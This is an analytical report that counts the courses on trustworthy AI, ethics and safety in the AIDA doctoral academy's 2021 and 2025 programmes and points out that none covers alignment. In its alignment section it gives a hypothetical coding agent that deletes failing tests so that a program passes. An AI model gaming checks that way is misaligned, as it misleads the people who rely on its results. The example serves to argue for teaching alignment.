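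Baeza-Yates's session was mainly an introduction, and the Paris-Saclay course appears to have been the same. They help students notice that a project raises an ethical problem, which has some value, but students would have to learn elsewhere how to fix it. KU Leuven's semester course goes much deeper and should teach students to reason about a legal or ethical case, though it does not appear to teach them to test a system.

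KInIT's course is harder to classify because it teaches ALTAI, a method that students can apply to their own projects but whose results depend heavily on what the team already knows. To answer the fairness questions, for example, a team has to state which definition of fairness it has chosen and whether it considered others. A student who had taken only this course might struggle to answer them, and Ntoutsi's lecture would be good preparation.

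## How much of the curriculum concerns trustworthiness and safety

About one in nine course titles in AIDA's programmes concerns trustworthiness, and the share of teaching time is probably a little smaller. A course counts if a main subject of its title is explainability, adversarial attacks or robustness, fairness or bias, privacy, ethics, law, or trustworthy AI in general. Titles are a crude guide to content, but they are used here because many of the courses have no public syllabus.

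Two programmes are detailed enough to count the sessions on trustworthiness and safety: the course table that Pitas and colleagues published in February 2021, and the tentative programme of AICET 2025, the summer event that AIDA and the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki organised in July 2025.

### The 2021 course table

The table has 38 courses in three strands plus electives.

| Strand | Courses | ECTS credits | Courses that count | Their credits |
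|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI core | 12 | 43.5 | 2 | 3 |
| AI and media | 15 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| AI and society | 4 | 14 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Electives | 7 | 17.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 115 | 4 | 9.5 |

The four courses are "Explainability and Interpretability in Machine Learning", "Adversarial Learning and Explainable AI", "AI Ethics and Regulation" and "IP/IT Law and Emerging Technologies". They make up about 11% of the courses and 8% of the credits. (Two of the media courses had no credits assigned, so they add nothing to the total of 115.)

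The share of credits is lower because three of the four are short courses. The only one of the 17 semester courses that counts is KU Leuven's course on ethics and regulation, which accounts for more than half of the 9.5 credits. Without it, the share of credits would be about 4%.

Two courses are borderline. "Advanced Deep Learning" covers bias mitigation and the interpretation of networks, but these are only two of about six topics. Including the whole course raises the shares to 13% of both courses and credits. The course on IP and IT law also covers nanotechnology and biotechnology, and leaving it out lowers the shares to 8% of courses and 7% of credits.

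For comparison, nine of the 38 titles are about computer vision or image processing, and they carry 30.5 credits, or 27% of the total. Three more are about games. This mix is unsurprising, because AI4Media's partners filled the table with their own specialities.

The table was partly a plan, since the partners had opened only 21 courses by then. The spring 2021 programme is closer to what students could take. Two of its ten offerings were on explainability, neither with a date, and none was on ethics or law. Pitas and colleagues had marked both KU Leuven courses as spring courses, but neither appears in the programme. The drafts for summer and autumn added a deep learning school, a course on image processing and one on AI for games, so two of the 13 offerings listed for the year so far were on explainability.

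Trustworthiness and safety made up a larger share of AIDA's free lectures than of its courses. AIDA planned to invite leading researchers to speak on current topics, with an emphasis on society, security, privacy and trustworthiness. Of the first five lectures, held or scheduled between January and March 2021, Pietro Perona's was on measuring algorithmic bias in face analysis and Andreas Geiger's was on robust self-driving. However, five lectures are a very small sample, and an hour's talk is much easier to arrange than a course.

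### The 2025 summer event

The tentative programme from the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki has 42 items: 14 invited lectures, two workshops or special sessions, eight items on core AI, eight on applications, five for industry and five on social aspects and ethics. Five of the 42 count, or about 12%:

- an invited lecture on trustworthy machine learning in multimodal applications
- an invited lecture on AI regulation and liability
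- a tutorial on adversarial attacks and defences
- a tutorial on assessing explainable AI quantitatively
- a tutorial on AI bias, with applications to computer vision

A wider rule that also covered disinformation, forensics and the social impact of AI would add four items: a special session on disinformation, a tutorial on multimedia forensics, an online course on the effects of AI on society and the environment, and a tutorial on using design thinking for positive social impact. The total would then be nine, or about 21%. The forensics tutorial also has "Explainable Artificial Intelligence" in its title, although apparently as a tool for forensics. Counting every title with that term would raise the narrow rule's total to six, or 14%.

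The items differ a lot in length, and all five in the narrow group are short. A lecture lasted one hour, a tutorial half a day and a short course one or two days. None of the 11 short courses counts. If half a day is four hours and a full day eight, a rough estimate of the teaching time is:

- 14 lectures: 14 hours
- 13 tutorials: 52 hours
- 11 short courses: 88 hours at one day each, or 176 at two

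The two lectures and three tutorials that count as teaching on trustworthiness and safety total 14 hours. That is 9% of the estimated total if every short course lasted one day (154 hours), and 6% if every one lasted two days (242 hours). The estimate leaves out the four remaining items, which had no standard length.

The programme's tracks are a poor guide to which courses concern trustworthiness and safety. Only one of the five items under "Social aspects of AI. Ethical AI", the tutorial on bias, passes the narrow rule. Another is a short course on using ChatGPT as a learning tool. The tutorials on adversarial attacks and explainability were in the core track instead.

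The organisers expected the list to grow, and it did change. It does not include the lecture on bias and fairness that Ntoutsi prepared for the event, at least not under that title. Adding that lecture would bring the total on trustworthiness and safety to six out of 43, or 14%.

### Why this is not a trend

The narrow share is nearly the same in both years, at 11% in 2021 and 12% in 2025. The wider rule seems to show a large increase, from 11% to 21%. The 2021 share stays at 11% under that rule because none of the other titles from that year is clearly about disinformation, forensics or social impact. Neither comparison is strong evidence of how AIDA's teaching has changed.

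The first list is a curriculum of courses, many of which would last a semester, while the second is a week of lectures and short sessions, where a talk on a social topic is easy to fit in. Both lists are also short, so adding or removing one entry changes either share by about 2.5 percentage points.

The contributors also changed after the 2021 table, for which only AI4Media's partners supplied courses. TAILOR, the network devoted to trustworthy AI, had not formally joined yet, so the table may understate what the academy offered once all five projects had joined. In a message to students in the autumn, Pitas mentioned 14 short courses and seven semester courses or lecture series but did not list their titles.

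Measuring the trend properly would require the titles of all the courses AIDA has run. Efi P put the number at 99 over the four years to September 2025, excluding summer schools. Four courses on trustworthy AI and ethics, from Pompeu Fabra, Idiap, KInIT and Paris-Saclay, can be traced to that period with reasonable confidence. If AIDA included all four in its total, they make up 4% of it. This is a minimum, because a university could easily have run a course on fairness or AI law without leaving much trace online. But for the share to match the 11% of 2021, about seven more of the 99 courses would have to be on these subjects.

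AI4Media's *Public Reports* is missing two reports on the academy, due in August 2022 and August 2024, that might have filled the gap.

### Headings and actual courses

Trustworthiness is more prominent in the structure of the curriculum than in the courses. In 2021, AI ethics was one of 13 subject areas and belonged to the smallest strand, "AI and society". Affective computing (systems that recognise or respond to emotion) and human-robot interaction carried 7.5 of that strand's 14 credits, so a student could have taken more than half of it without any ethics or law.

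By April 2025, AI4Europe had described a taxonomy for the EU's AI-on-Demand platform that was "fully compatible" with AIDA's PhD curriculum. It has 11 main headings, made up of seven core modules and four specialised pillars. The core modules cover the basics of AI, the main approaches to it, decision-making, machine learning, computer vision, language processing, and AI ethics and governance. The pillars are data-driven learning, human-centric AI, trustworthy AI, and AI for media, society and democracy. Two of the 11 headings (18%) are about trustworthiness or ethics.

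The pillars closely match the four research networks that helped found AIDA. The media pillar corresponds to AI4Media, the trustworthy AI pillar to TAILOR, data-driven learning to ELISE and human-centric AI to HumanE-AI-Net. The draft memorandum had already suggested one strand per project. Trustworthy AI therefore probably has a pillar because the EU funded a network on it, and having a pillar doesn't indicate how many courses cover the subject.

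Adding a module heading is easier than finding a lecturer to teach a course. The 2021 table included an explainability course that had no host yet, and the module on ethics and governance could similarly have little teaching in it. The heading does at least give lecturers an obvious place to list courses on these subjects, and it helps students find them.

### Coverage of the seven EU requirements

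The courses also cover the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI unevenly. In the table below, "2025" marks items from the tentative programme of the summer event.

| Requirement | Main courses | Little or nothing visible on |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | KU Leuven (autonomy), KInIT | how to supervise a system in operation |
| Technical robustness and safety | Idiap, Florence, 2025 tutorial on adversarial attacks | failures without an attacker, fallback plans |
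| Privacy and data governance | Idiap, KU Leuven (data protection law) | data quality |
| Transparency | HES-SO Valais, Bordeaux, Florence, 2025 tutorial on explainable AI | documentation and traceability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Pompeu Fabra, Ntoutsi, 2025 tutorial on bias | accessibility |
| Societal and environmental well-being | KU Leuven (media and fake news), 2025 session on disinformation and e-course on social impact | how to measure energy use |
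| Accountability | KU Leuven (enforcement), KInIT, 2025 lecture on regulation and liability | how to audit a system |

KInIT's course could go in every row, since ALTAI covers all seven requirements, but its two sessions can't have covered each one in depth. The Paris-Saclay course is harder to place because AIDA's invitation describes the ethics of technology in very general terms.

Transparency, fairness, privacy and robustness each have their own courses or tutorials. These are established research areas within machine learning, with methods that a computer scientist can teach and students can program. Oversight and accountability appear only as parts of broader courses or in teaching on law. They depend more on how an organisation works, including who watches the system, who can stop it, what records the developers keep and who hears complaints. Few of the computer vision and machine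 learning researchers who supply most of AIDA's courses would already have a lecture on these subjects.

Even the better-covered requirements have gaps. The teaching on robustness is almost entirely about adversarial attacks. For instance, the outline of Idiap's course in the notice from SCAI covers an attacker's goals and knowledge, and defences against attacks. But systems often fail with no attacker involved, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ slightly from the training data. Ntoutsi's slides mention such shifts in the data as a source of bias, but no course in the table is mainly about them.

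Societal well-being has the weakest match between heading and content. Baeza-Yates's lecture at Universitat Pompeu Fabra treated wasted computing power as one of five challenges, and the 2025 online course had the environment in its title. Neither was a course on measuring or reducing a model's energy use, skills that a PhD student who trains large models could apply immediately.

### AI alignment and the oversight of capable systems

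None of the 80 titles in the two programmes is about AI alignment, dangerous-capability evaluation or human oversight of capable agents. Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. Capable agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. All three subjects are also absent from the plans, both the 11 headings of the 2025 taxonomy and the 24 topics on which the organisers of the summer event invited proposals.

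A lecturer may discuss alignment in a course with another title. KU Leuven's ethics syllabus includes safety and security, and the 2025 event had a workshop on "AI Mellontology", AIDA's name for its discussions of the future of AI. The workshop's subject was AI, intelligence, life and society, so it could have included alignment.

The existing courses on robustness are not a substitute for teaching alignment. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. The agent has met the company's measure of success without doing what the company wanted. Nobody has tampered with the agent's input, so a defence against adversarial examples would not help. Students of alignment learn to look for such failures and to design training that makes them less likely.

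Explainability is closer to what supervising an agent requires, but the methods in AIDA's courses, such as heatmaps, mostly explain single predictions. Someone supervising an agent needs to know why it chose a long series of actions, and whether its own account of them is accurate. The EU's requirement of human oversight is also harder to meet with agents, because a person can't step in at the right moment if the agent works faster than anyone can follow.

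The absence of courses on alignment was unremarkable in 2021, because AIDA's partners were mainly opening courses they already taught, and few European universities had one on the subject. It is more noticeable in 2025, when the programme had caught up with the technology in other ways. At least seven of the 42 titles were about generative AI, foundation models, transformers or ChatGPT, none of which appear in the 2021 titles. The University of Debrecen's description of the 2026 event also lists agent-based systems among the advances that make new training necessary.

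This could be read as a gap in doctoral training. Many of these students will go on to build or deploy such systems, yet a student could take every course on trustworthy AI that AIDA is known to have offered without learning how to test an agent for unwanted behaviour.

Alternatively, AIDA may never have been meant to cover the whole field. It shares courses that complement a student's own doctoral programme, which may teach subjects missing from AIDA's catalogue. *Mapping of AI-oriented PhD programmes at TAILOR partners*, by Sokol and Flach, gives some support for this. It surveyed TAILOR's 54 partners, mainly through their websites, and found that 44 offered relevant training. Oxford's doctoral programme in autonomous systems had a module on "Autonomous Systems Safety & Governance", and Pisa's data science programme had courses on algorithm accountability, privacy and big data ethics.

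Under the same counting rule, seven of the 68 courses listed for Pisa (10%) and one of Oxford's 16 modules (6%) qualify. These are only two programmes, but they suggest AIDA's 11 or 12% is about normal for a technical doctorate.

The survey also shows that a course can exist at a member university without appearing in the catalogue. Trento listed "Ethics and Law of Artificial Intelligence" for its own PhD students, but the three courses it contributed to AIDA's 2021 table were on deep learning, computer vision and affective computing. The survey is undated, so the ethics course may have started after that table was made, but AIDA could probably find more teaching on ethics and law just by asking its members.

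Alignment would be harder to add in this way. None of the courses that Sokol and Flach list for Oxford, Pisa or Trento has "alignment" in its title, although Oxford's safety module comes close, and all three universities may have added something since. AIDA's purpose reasonably explains why the subject is missing, but that is little help to students whose own university doesn't teach it either. A shared catalogue is most useful to those students, and judging by Idiap's course, two researchers and a professor could introduce them to alignment in two mornings.
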